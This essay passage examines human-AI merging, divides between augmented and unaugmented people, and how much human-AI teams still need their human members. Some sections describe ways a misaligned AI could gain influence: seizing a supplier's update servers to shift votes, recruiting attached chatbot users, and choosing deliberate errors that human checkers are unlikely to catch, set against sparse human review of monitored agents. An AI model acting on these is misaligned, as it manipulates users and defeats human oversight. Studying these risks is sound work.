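A third party, the AI's supplier, usually has power over the pair as well. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was helping to fund Merge Labs, the brain-interface company Altman co-founded. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI says it expects such interfaces to benefit from AI that can "interpret intent" and cope with limited, noisy signals. Whoever trained that AI would influence how it resolved unclear cases. If a man's brain signals fitted both "buy the usual brand" and "show me the alternatives", the software would have to guess, and its supplier might have an interest in which one it chose.

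Erler and Müller consider a similar problem with AI advisers, which a company could program to nudge users towards choices that benefited the company or its business partners. They suggest certifying AI advisers, much as some professions certify human ones, and designing them to justify every recommendation in detail. But each update could undo the benefit of certification unless someone retested the adviser. An adviser with a hidden aim might also give convincing justifications for bad advice.

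Updates could matter a great deal in a conflict because they would reach so many people at once. If 50 million people relied on one company's AI, an update that changed how 2% of them voted would move a million votes. None of those voters would need to know they were part of a bloc. A misaligned AI that took control of the company's servers would gain the same influence without having to persuade people one by one.

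The supplier could also withdraw the AI. Zheng and Meister report that the major companies behind one type of artificial-vision implant have already gone out of business, leaving people with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Those implants had never restored useful sight, so the patients lost less than a person who depended on an AI for memory or judgement would. Such a person might obey almost any demand to keep the service running. In a war, a government could make such demands through a company based in its territory.

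People could partly protect themselves by running an AI on their own computers and refusing remote updates, so that nobody could switch it off or alter it from a distance. But they would still have to trust the training it received before they installed it, and it would fall behind newer systems. Some people might feel pressure to give up this protection to compete.

### Digital humans or merged humans?

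Uploads are another way to give human minds the advantages of computers. In *Digital humans vs merge with AI?*, mishka and Nathan Helm-Burger debate which route is safer. Helm-Burger uses "digital human" to mean an emulated brain that can change only in the ways a biological brain can. It could not rewire itself at will or let other software adjust its neurons, and it need not be a copy of a particular person.

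Helm-Burger prefers digital humans to merged systems because the easiest way to make a merged system more powerful is to enlarge the AI, so competition would make the human part less and less important. Under his rules, a digital human would stay human in structure however fast it ran. He also fears gradual self-modification. A digital worker who made herself slightly more devoted to her job would care slightly less about everything else, and so would find the next change easier to accept.

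His debating partner, who writes as mishka, doubts that digital humans would keep to the rules. They would know that breaking the rules could make them many orders of magnitude more capable, and that temptation would last as long as they existed. Society would have to rely on their promises and on technical barriers. Helm-Burger concedes that the attempt might fail but thinks it is worth making.

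According to mishka, interfaces that read the brain without surgery might advance quickly enough to compete with pure AI, whereas brain emulation may be too far off. Teams of people merged with AI could then help with AI safety research when it was most needed. People could also disconnect regularly, take a long break and decide whether to reconnect. Helm-Burger agrees about the timing and sees emulation's slow progress as an advantage because it leaves time to write regulations. But he doesn't think having a human part is enough to make a merged system trustworthy, because developers can retrain the AI part and captors can brainwash or torture the human part.

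Helm-Burger would therefore treat a closely joined human-AI team much like an AI. It should stay in a secure computing environment, gain no power of its own and build no new AIs. People without AI enhancement should check its findings. When mishka asked what full checking would involve, Helm-Burger settled for a level of confidence that matched the risk, because he thinks there is too little time for maximum caution.

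These precautions make sense for a research team, but they defeat Musk's purpose for merging, which is to keep humans powerful among AIs. A merged human confined to a secure laboratory would have little power. If society lifted the restrictions, it would have to trust the AI part, and people who could trust the AI might not need to merge with it. Regular disconnection is more promising, because it lets the person review the pair's work without the AI's help. It would work only while the person could still manage without the AI. An accountant who had forgotten how to read a balance sheet, for example, would learn little from reviewing the pair's accounts alone.

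### Joining without an implant

Helm-Burger's examples of merging include one that needs no surgery, in which an AI supplies much of what a group of people see and hear and takes instructions from them. Someone who asks a chatbot about work, money and love for several hours a day may already be closer to shared control than a patient who moves a cursor with an implant.

In 2025, some users began to act on behalf of their chatbots. On forums such as Reddit, some posted manifestos, written largely by the chatbots, claiming that AIs were conscious or deserved rights. Others shared prompts intended to bring out the same personality in other people's chatbots. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o campaigned for its return, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

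This is thin evidence that AIs can recruit people. The posts came from people who chose to publish them, so they don't show how common the behaviour was, and some of those people may have been joking or playing a role. Many may have believed in machine consciousness before they used a chatbot. The campaign for GPT-4o also had an ordinary explanation, since customers often protest when a company withdraws something they like. Coca-Cola brought back its old recipe in 1985 after a similar outcry. But a chatbot, unlike a soft drink, can write a petition on its own behalf for every user, in words chosen to suit each of them.

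A misaligned AI could use such attachments long before anyone had a fast brain implant. Its supporters would have living brains and human families, and they might sincerely believe they were acting for themselves. Some would be right, because people can freely decide to campaign for a cause that an AI introduced to them. A rule that counted every mind on a living brain as human would count none of these supporters as being on the AI's side.

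A person who often follows an AI's advice may still be in control, since it is sensible to follow good advice. To test this, researchers could ask volunteers to state their aims in a low-stakes game, then give half of them AI advice that served those aims and the other half advice that worked against them. If both groups followed the advice equally often, they would have given up control. If heavy chatbot users did this more than other people, they might have been more trusting to begin with. To test whether chatbot use had made them more trusting, researchers would have to assign people at random to heavy or light use for several months before the game.

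## Would augmented and unaugmented people become opposing camps?

Augmentation could divide people even if every augmented person stayed in control of their own decisions. Writers on genetic engineering worried about this in the 1990s, long before anyone edited a human embryo. They mostly feared that rich families would buy advantages for their children that poorer families could never match. If they were right, humans might already be split into two camps before any conflict with AI began.

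### Silver's genetic classes

In *It's not the meek who will inherit*, the Princeton geneticist Lee Silver (1998) imagines the United States in 2350. A tenth of Americans, the "GenRich", carry synthetic genes that clinics first put into embryos in the 21st century. They control the economy and the media and send their children to private schools. Everyone else, the "Naturals", does low-paid work, and their state schools teach only what those jobs require. Some Natural families bought their way into the upper class in the 22nd and 23rd centuries, but hardly any still do, because each generation of GenRich parents has added new enhancements to the ones it inherited. Nine in ten married couples with one partner from each group are infertile, and scientists expect the groups to be separate species by the end of the millennium.

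Silver doubts that laws could prevent this. Governments can guard the materials for a nuclear weapon, which costs billions of dollars, but a clinic that alters embryos could run as a small business anywhere in the world. That is a good reason to expect some people to evade a ban. But in Silver's story, a tenth of Americans, about 34 million people at today's population, return to the clinics in every generation. Millions of families could hardly do that in secret, so a ban that failed to stop the very rich might still prevent a class from forming.

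The prediction of separate species is the weakest part. Silver supports it with dog breeding, which turned wolves into poodles and St Bernards within a hundred generations. But poodles and St Bernards can still interbreed, and 2350 is only about a dozen human generations away.

Marriage customs would matter more than infertility. Suppose a clinic changes many small variants in a man's genes, giving him 16 extra points of IQ. If he has a child with a Natural, the child inherits about half the gain, or 8 points on average. If his descendants keep having children with Naturals, the average gain falls to 4 points in his grandchildren and 2 in his great-grandchildren. The advantage lasts only if GenRich people marry one another or keep buying it. Silver's argument therefore depends more on his social claims, such as the separate schools and the parents who discourage mixed marriages, than on his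 genetics.

### What makes a divide last

New technologies often become cheap. According to *Metzl Select Quotes* (Metzl, 2024), a publisher's selection from his book, reading a whole human genome cost $2.7 billion in 2003, $4,000 in 2015 and as little as $100 in 2024. From 2015 to 2024, the price fell by about a third a year. At that rate, an enhancement that cost $1 million would cost $10,000 after about eleven years. But enhancements might not get cheaper that fast, because machines do most of the work of sequencing, while implants need surgeons and edited embryos need fertility clinics. A cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in the United States still costs more than $10,000, almost fifty years after the first IVF birth.

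The philosopher Allen Buchanan is more hopeful. In his 2011 book *Beyond Humanity?* he argues that enhancements would not necessarily be luxuries that the rich keep to themselves. Literacy and computers also raised mental abilities, and someone who can read gains when other people can read too. Governments want productive workers, so they have a reason to spread such abilities, as they already do by paying for schools. Buchanan also proposed an international institute to help valuable inventions reach poor countries sooner.

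The history of literacy supports his view of the direction of change but not its speed. People have been writing for about five thousand years, and more than 700 million adults still cannot read. His argument is also weaker for advantages that depend on being ahead of others. Disease resistance is worth at least as much to a child when everyone has it, but a higher exam score does not help a candidate compete for a hundred university places if every candidate's score rises by the same amount. Parents who had paid for the higher score would therefore have a reason to oppose subsidies for others.

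Whether people who miss an enhancement at first can get it later depends on the enhancement. If the price of an implant falls from $1 million in 2040 to $10,000 in 2051, an adult who could not afford it in 2040 can get it in 2051. But if an embryo edit works by changing how the brain forms, a girl whose parents could not afford it in 2040 will never have it. Cheap editing in 2051 might help her own children, but it would also put her behind people eleven years younger, so the class divide would become partly a divide between age groups.

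| | Implant that adults can buy | Genetic change in an embryo |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits when the price falls | Anyone alive who can have surgery | Only later children |
| What children inherit | Perhaps money to buy their own | About half the gain, if the other parent has none |
| Time between improvements | Years | A generation |
| Reversal | Switching it off, or more surgery | Only in descendants |

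Late access does not always mean a growing gap. If each generation of genetic improvements adds 5 points of IQ, and poor families get each one two generations late, the gap stays at 10 points. It grows if the improvements themselves grow. Suppose they add 5 points, then 10, 20, 40 and 80. After four generations the leading families have gained 75 points and the others 15, a gap of 60. A generation later the gap is 120. (IQ scores mean little so far above the average, but the arithmetic would be the same for any ability.)

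The advantage from implants could compound faster because their owners would not have to wait for another generation. If every upgrade raised earnings by 10% and a new one appeared every five years, a person who bought four of them would earn 46% more and could more easily afford the fifth. But someone who started late could catch up by skipping the earlier models and buying the latest, unless the benefit came from years of practice with the device.

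Even genetic changes are reversible, though not for the person who has them. A review of Francis Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* in The American Prospect raises the question of whether a later generation could undo them. Nick Bostrom thinks it could (*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, 2005), because descendants who wanted lower intelligence or shorter lives would have the technology to arrange it. This answers the worry that parents would bind their descendants forever, but it does little to close a divide, because families who are ahead would rarely want to go back.

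### Equal rights for unequal people

A lasting gap in ability need not become a gap in rights, but the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004) fears in *Transhumanism* that it would. He says equality might be the "first victim" of attempts to improve on human nature. Liberal societies long denied women and black people equal rights, and slowly came to accept that being human was enough to have them. Fukuyama thinks this acceptance rests on a belief in a shared human essence that matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. People who changed that essence might claim greater rights than those left behind, and citizens of poor countries would be the most likely to be left behind.

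The magazine Reason disputed that changing people means changing their essence. If engineers corrected a gene for suicidal depression, their patients' descendants would surely still be human, and antidepressants already do something similar. Fukuyama's own premise is that the human essence outweighs differences in intelligence, so raising someone's intelligence should leave that essence intact. His argument needs a kind of change that would remove the essence, but he doesn't name one.

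Bostrom adds that a society can grant moral status to one group without taking it from another, as Western countries did when they extended full status to men without property, women and non-white people. He sees no reason why they could not do the same for enhanced people. But those groups all had less power than the people admitting them, and enhanced people might have more.

Fukuyama also asks whether anyone could realistically choose not to follow once some people had moved ahead. This question is harder to answer, and it doesn't depend on a human essence. Unaugmented people could keep all their legal rights but be unable to use many of them in practice. The law already stops children from voting and from signing most contracts because they are considered not competent. An augmented majority might sincerely decide that managing a pension fund, or serving on a jury in a complicated trial,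 required abilities that unaugmented adults lacked.

### A moral status above personhood

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2012) that enhanced people might deserve more than others. He is replying to Buchanan, who treats personhood as a threshold in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). For Buchanan, a person is a being that can reason about what to do, answer for its actions and hold others to account. He holds that every being above this threshold has the same moral status, so enhancement would make a person more capable without raising their status.

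Agar suggests that the threshold could be weak, with another above it. A language school puts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish classes. Students in the intermediate class can differ a good deal in ability and still belong there, but one who is far enough ahead of the others would move up. Similarly, the differences among existing humans might be too small to affect moral status, while a much larger difference would affect it.

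Agar's evidence is that rocks have no moral status, sheep have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning has no obvious upper limit, so he thinks it unlikely that the series stops with humans. Buchanan asks what the standard for a higher status would be. Agar answers that ordinary people can't describe it, because anyone who fully understood it would already meet it. He argues that they should trust enhanced minds about it, as he trusts mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1.

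The practical danger comes from what Agar calls supreme opportunities, such as the chance to cure a disease. Most people accept that it can be right to sacrifice a few innocent people in an extreme emergency, for example to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. They don't accept lethal experiments on people to cure a disease, but many do accept such experiments on monkeys. If enhanced people stood as far above ordinary humans as humans stand above monkeys, they might be entitled to experiment on ordinary humans, who would be useful subjects because they were so closely related to the enhanced. The subjects could expect little in return, since no hospital would treat a monkey for Parkinson's disease before a human patient. Agar concludes that nobody should risk creating enhanced people, even though he assumes they would behave perfectly morally.

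Rocks, sheep and people are only three cases, which is weak evidence for a fourth, and they differ in kind. Sheep can feel, unlike rocks, and people can also answer for their actions. Enhancement might only give people more of an ability they already have. The comparison with mathematics doesn't support Agar's argument either, because a student can check that 0.999… equals 1. If x = 0.999…, then 10x = 9.999…, and subtracting x from both sides leaves 9x = 9, so x = 1. An ordinary person could not check an enhanced person's claim to be worth more, and the enhanced person would benefit from being believed.

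A claim of superiority could divide people even if it were false. Aristocrats and slaveholders believed they were superior without any enhancement. Buchanan's threshold gives unaugmented people a good reason to reject such a claim, but augmented people could still believe it.

### Would one group attack the other?

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the lawyers Annas, Andrews and Isasi argue that cloning would lead to attempts to make better children, and that success would produce a new species. They think the new species would probably regard ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary humans who foresaw this might kill its members first. The article therefore describes genetic changes of this kind as potential weapons of mass destruction.

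Annas and colleagues drafted a treaty to prevent this, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Countries that joined would have to outlaw pregnancies from cloned or genetically modified embryos, and could not exempt themselves from any part of it. In a footnote, they dismiss the alternative of giving everyone equal access as "pie in the sky", because fewer than a tenth of the world's people had modern medical care. *Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature* (Kornienko, 2025) cites their argument as an example of the fear that genetic enhancement endangers the human species.

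Annas had presented the historical evidence two years earlier in *The Man on the Moon, Immortality and Other Millennial Myths*. Starting with the Crusades, he argues that people throughout the last thousand years justified killing by labelling their enemies subhuman. But the killers and their victims belonged to the same species, so we can't judge from this history how much a real biological difference would add to the danger. It might add something, since propagandists would have a fact to exaggerate.

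The pre-emptive attack is also hard to picture if the changes are genetic. Edited children would take about twenty years to grow up. During that time unaugmented people, including some of the children's parents, would run the government and the army. They could ban further editing or subsidise it for everyone, and either would be much easier than fighting a war. There would be less time for such measures if adults gained power quickly through implants.

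A ban could deepen the divide, even though the draft treaty expresses concern that altered people would be treated unequally. If their conception were a crime, children from illegal clinics would have a reason to hide their origins, and their neighbours would have a reason to try to identify them.

In reply to Annas and colleagues, Bostrom points out that modern societies already contain people of very unequal strength and intelligence, and that laws and courts stop the more capable from enslaving the rest. He also expects modified people to form a continuum that overlaps with unmodified people, rather than a separate species. Like Hanson, who uses the example of short people, he doubts that everyone who shared a trait would gang up on the rest.

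The continuum of augmentation is a good answer to Silver, because people with an implant, an edited gene or a prescription might have little in common with one another. But a government could still divide people by law into augmented and unaugmented. Ancestry is a continuum too, and American states still passed laws that sorted everyone into white and coloured. Courts would also protect unaugmented people less reliably if nearly all the judges and police officers were augmented.

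### De Garis's three camps

Silver describes two camps, as do Annas and colleagues. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, predicts two or three, and he sorts people by what they want instead of what they are. "Cosmists" want to build godlike machines, which he calls artilects. "Terrans" want to stop them, because the machines might exterminate humanity. "Cyborgs" want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. De Garis was already writing about these dilemmas in May 1989, in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990).

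De Garis expects a war in the second half of this century. Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk the lives of billions of people, and they would have to strike before the machines existed. Cosmists could follow the same reasoning, so they would arm themselves in advance. Some Cyborgs propose avoiding the war by having everyone become an artilect, so that no humans would be left to fight over them.

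De Garis thinks Terrans would count Cyborgs as Cosmists, so the three camps would fight as two. He estimates that a brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits per second and that a hand-held device built at the scale of atoms could process 10⁴⁰, a trillion trillion times as many. In a person who combined the two, the brain's contribution would be negligible. In Vice's *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he says that if someone added a grain of such material to a newborn baby's brain, the baby would be "no longer human". He expects the sight of more and more Cyborgs to make Terrans attack sooner.

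His forecast of billions of deaths is weak. He extrapolates to the end of this century from the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million). Three wars chosen for their size don't establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. The hardware he describes also does not exist.

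De Garis's way of sorting people is more useful than his dates, because opinions about AI might not depend on augmentation. A paralysed woman with an implant could be a Terran, who opposes building artilects, and an unaugmented investor could be a Cosmist, who supports it. Suppose 30% of people were augmented, and half of each group wanted to build artilects. Each army would then be 30% augmented, and an implant wouldn't show which side someone was on. De Garis's two-sided war requires nearly everyone with an implant to welcome artilects, or at least requires Terrans to believe that they do.

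### What people think of augmentation

De Garis often asks his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction. They usually split evenly, and the vote seldom goes beyond 60 to 40. People who attend a talk on godlike machines are an unusual group, so we can infer little about everyone else from these votes.

The Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults more modest questions in November 2021. It found that 56% thought widespread use of brain chips to improve thinking would be a bad idea for society, and 13% thought it would be a good idea. Respondents were split on editing a baby's genes to reduce the risk of serious disease, with 30% for, 30% against and 39% unsure. The first question was about enhancement and the second about illness, so the results don't show that people prefer editing to implants. Pew also found that 59% would find brain chips more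 acceptable if users could turn the effects on and off. Reversibility may therefore affect how others treat augmented people, as well as how long a divide lasts.

In experiments published in 2019, Noah Castelo, Bernd Schmitt and Miklos Sarvary studied attitudes towards people who use products to improve their mental abilities, rather than towards the products themselves. Participants saw people who raised their abilities above the normal level as more like robots and less capable of emotion. They did not see people who used the same products to restore lost abilities this way. If that is typical, the goodwill people now show paralysed patients with implants is a poor guide to how they would treat healthy users.

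Participants in such studies judge strangers from a description, and may judge a colleague or a sister more kindly. Attitudes also change with familiarity. Many people found in vitro fertilisation disturbing before the first birth in 1978, and few now think of children conceived that way as a separate kind of person. But those children have no advantage over their classmates, so the example is not evidence about envy.

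### Would a common threat close the divide?

A misaligned AI would give augmented and unaugmented people the same enemy. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys to a summer camp in Oklahoma and divided them into two groups, which became hostile when they competed for prizes. The hostility faded after the researchers gave the boys problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply. The United States and the Soviet Union also fought Nazi Germany together, although their alliance collapsed within a few years of victory.

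Each side in these examples needed the other. Augmented people would need unaugmented people if most soldiers, farmers and engineers had no augmentations. If a small augmented minority could run the defence alone, it would have less reason to share power, and unaugmented people would have less reason to expect gratitude afterwards.

Trust would depend on the kind of augmentation. People with edited genes run no software, so an AI could not take them over through an update, and the threat from AI might quickly bring them closer to unaugmented people. People with implants could be a security risk. If an AI had secretly gained control of one implant in a hundred, an army that dismissed everyone with an implant would lose 99 loyal people for each compromised one. It might still dismiss them all if it could not tell who was compromised, since a single compromised officer could give away its plans.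 The AI could then offer the dismissed people protection or better implants, and some might accept.

Augmented and unaugmented people could become opposing camps only if many augmented adults existed by the time of the conflict, which is unlikely if the shorter AI forecasts are right. The divide that could form soonest is between people who do most of their work through AI systems and people who don't, because it requires no medical procedure.

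## Do human-AI teams keep needing their human members?

Human-AI teams would be hard to split in a conflict only while their human members still contributed something. Laws and owners might keep people in their jobs long after they stopped contributing. People often stop improving a team's performance on a well-defined task once AI is clearly better at it. They seem to stay useful for longer when someone has to decide what the work should achieve or supply facts that the AI cannot find on its own.

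### Centaur chess

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a new form of the game he called advanced chess, in which both players could consult a chess program, or engine, before each move. They drew the match 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Six games are too few to be sure, but the engines seem to have removed much of his advantage, probably by warning both players of tactical mistakes.

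Later "freestyle" tournaments let contestants combine people and programs however they liked, and such teams became known as centaurs. The first large freestyle tournament took place online in 2005. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, three grandmasters with computers and human helpers knocked out every opponent that relied mainly on a computer except an unknown entrant called ZackS, who went on to win. ZackS was two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran several engines and had learned which to trust in which positions. They were far weaker players than the grandmasters, so they contributed mostly skill in managing programs. The idea spread beyond chess, and in 2016 Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary, was recommending "centaur warfighting".

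By then it was doubtful whether centaurs still had an advantage. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years, using a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate the moves. When the performances were ranked by how often they matched the 2013 engine's top choice, teams took 8 of the top 10 places and 85 of the top 100. When they were ranked by the average size of their errors, teams took slightly fewer than half of the top places. This might mean that people usually chose well among the engines' suggestions but occasionally made a large mistake. But many of the engine-only games had longer time limits, which would have reduced the engines' errors.

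ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* mentions a poll in which many contestants wanted slower games, mainly because these might give humans a better chance. A human-led team could still win in 2014. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* reports that Anson Williams and his helpers finished first of 30 entrants, a point ahead of the runner-up. In a large freestyle event in 2017, an engine came first and the best centaur, or human-AI team, came third. Kasparov said that year that a centaur with a good operator could still beat the best computers.

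Correspondence chess should suit human helpers best, because players have days for each move and the main federation allows engines. But at one count, the world championship that began in 2022 had produced 126 draws and no wins. A qualifying event from 2024 had produced 136 draws and one win, and the loser of that game had played a move outside the engine's top five suggestions. The draws don't prove that people add nothing, because engines now play so well that hardly anyone loses with one, and a helper who improved a few moves would probably draw anyway.

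Human help therefore seems to have stopped adding measurable strength some time between 2008 and 2017. A better test would have the same engine play many games on the same hardware, with and without a human partner. Neither the tournaments nor Regan's comparison did that. The job left for people was to choose between engines that recommended different moves. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that this choice matters again because engines now work on quite different principles, but that a program makes the choice.

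### A hundred experiments

Researchers have tested human-AI teams on many tasks besides chess. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. These experiments gave 370 comparisons between the team and whichever partner did better alone.

On average, the team did worse than the better partner did alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, an average team would beat only about 41% of the better partner's solo results. It could still beat the weaker partner, and teams usually outperformed people who had no AI.

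Results varied widely by task. Teams did worse than the better partner alone when they had to make decisions, such as classifying an image or forecasting demand. By this measure, they did significantly better when they had to create something, such as a text, though few of the experiments involved creative work, so that result is less certain. Teams tended to beat both partners when people alone outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to lower the score when the AI was the stronger partner.

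In one of the experiments, people and an AI tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the team 69% (Clark, 2024, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*). In another, people and an AI classified photographs of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. People who knew birds could apparently tell when the AI was wrong, while people who could barely recognise a fake review could not.

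These experiments used AI from before mid-2023, much of it simple classifiers. Newer AI is stronger, which by itself would increase the number of tasks where adding a person lowers the score. But modern systems can also explain their answers and respond to objections, which might make them better partners.

### When does a checker help?

Whatever the task, a person who has the final say improves on the AI only if she corrects more of its errors than she introduces. Suppose the AI is right with probability p, she fixes a fraction f of its wrong answers, and she spoils a fraction s of its right ones. The team's accuracy then differs from the AI's by

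f(1 − p) − sp.

Take a checker who fixes 30% of errors and spoils 2% of right answers.

| AI accuracy | Errors fixed per 1,000 answers | Right answers spoiled per 1,000 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 45 | 17 | +2.8 points |
| 90% | 30 | 18 | +1.2 points |
| 95% | 15 | 19 | −0.4 points |
| 99% | 3 | 20 | −1.7 points |

She makes the team less accurate once the AI's accuracy passes f/(f + s), which here is 93.75%. Beyond that point, she has too few errors to catch and too many right answers to spoil, even though she is as good at her job as before. To still help when the AI is 99% accurate, she would have to spoil no more than about 3 right answers in 1,000.

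The formula also shows how much better people did with birds than with reviews. The bird team scored 17 points higher than the AI alone. The AI made 27 errors per 100 photographs, so the people must have corrected at least 63% of those errors. The review team scored 4 points lower than the AI alone, so if the people corrected 30% of its errors, they must also have changed about 17% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones.

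Real checkers would probably find the work harder as the AI improved, because the remaining errors would be the hard ones to see. If the checker in the table could fix only 10% of errors when the AI was 95% accurate, she would lower the team's accuracy by 1.4 points instead of 0.4.

An employer can improve the team's accuracy by giving the human checker fewer answers to check. Suppose an AI is 95% accurate, and half of its errors are among the 10% of answers it rates as least likely to be right. If she checks only those, she fixes 7.5 errors per 1,000 answers and makes 1.5 correct ones wrong, so she now raises accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. This depends on how well the AI's confidence ratings identify its errors.

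Some errors are also more serious than others. A pharmacist who wrongly stops a safe prescription causes a delay, but letting through a fatal dose kills someone. If each error the checker fixes matters five times as much as each one she introduces, she is well worth having when the AI is right 95% of the time, but still slightly harmful when it is right 99% of the time.

All of this assumes that the AI's errors are accidental. A misaligned AI trying to get a bad answer past the human checker would choose one she was unlikely to notice, so her success with ordinary mistakes would be weak evidence that she could catch deliberate ones. But she might still be the only obstacle, and an employer could reasonably keep her even if she slightly lowered average accuracy, provided she had some chance of catching deliberate errors.

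### AI teammates in offices and hospitals

Field experiments since the meta-analysis have mostly found large benefits from adding AI to human work. In a 2025 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI produced ideas 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI 0.37 better, and pairs with AI 0.39 better. For people with AI, adding a human partner therefore barely improved the average idea, although pairs with AI were the most likely to produce one of the very best ideas.

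Also in 2025, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral had about 2,300 people make advertisements with either a human or an AI partner. Those with an AI partner produced more per person and wrote better text, but their images were worse. When the researchers ran the advertisements online, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

These experiments show that AI can replace a human colleague, but not whether a team still needs its last human member, because none of them tested the AI working alone.

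Some medical studies have compared doctors using AI with AI alone. In a trial published in late 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors who could not scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors often kept their own view when the AI disagreed. In 2025 the same group tested 92 doctors on managing patients' treatment, where there is often no single right answer. GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by 6.5 points, to about the level GPT-4 reached alone. The margin of error was too wide to rule out that the doctors made the results moderately better or worse than GPT-4's alone.

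Both trials used written cases, so somebody had already examined the patient and chosen the relevant facts. Andrew Bean and colleagues studied what happens without that preparation. They asked about 1,300 members of the public to use a chatbot to work out what might be wrong in a medical scenario. When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models named one in roughly a third of cases, because they left out important details or misunderstood the replies. The participants made the results worse, but only a real patient would know where it hurt. A doctor who questions patients well might therefore add a great deal, even if the AI is better at diagnosis.

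Breast screening shows how a hospital can need fewer radiologists but still keep some. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI sorted the scans by risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest scans and one read the rest. Results published in 2025 showed that this method found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. The trial had no group without radiologists, so it can't show whether a human reader was necessary.

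### Reviewers who can't keep up

Software firms have gone furthest in handing work to AI. A programmer who wants to change a company's code submits a pull request, and colleagues traditionally review it before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at one company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. They reached the target after ten months. Monthly pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle.

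The company mostly solved this by letting AI review the code. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. Humans wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%. Because the volume had tripled, people still commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but AI reviewing grew faster.

If human review had been catching many serious errors, more bad code should have got through. But developers did not have to undo changes more often, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps people had never caught much. There may also be slow damage that these measures would not detect, such as code that nobody at the company understands any more. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

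Some programmers see human review as the bottleneck, while others want humans involved at every step, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The company StrongDM takes the first view to an extreme, instructing its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Speed gives firms a reason to drop reviewers who still improve the code. Suppose a change used to take four hours to write and one to review. If AI writes it ten times faster, the total falls from 5 hours to 1.4, so the firm works about 3.6 times as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law: the part of a process that nobody speeds up limits how fast the whole can go. Without the reviewer, the change takes 24 minutes and the firm works 12.5 times as fast. A rival that accepted slightly more bugs could therefore get far ahead of a firm that kept its reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic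 says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has run into the same limit with its human reviewers.

Anthropic also checked whether an AI reviewer would have prevented past failures of its website. According to its report *When AI builds itself*, automatic review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Its engineers had missed all of those bugs. The test doesn't show how many bugs the engineers had caught that the AI would have missed.

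### How often do AI researchers still intervene?

AI companies now publish figures on how much human help AI needs with their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that researchers gave to AI agents over six months. People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. By August, the agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work, and people set the research priorities.

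Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, since a researcher who redirects an agent rarely finds out what it would have done otherwise. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded.

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This result isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts a session as a success only if nobody had to correct Claude. More than half of OpenAI's successes in the four-to-eight-hour range would fail that test. The judge was again an AI, another copy of Claude.

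In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For roughly two thirds of the work, Claude does large portions under close human direction, and it does none of the work entirely alone.

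However, humans may review only a small share of what AIs do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. Each week, software monitors flagged about 100,000 records of their activity for a further automated check and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to a human.

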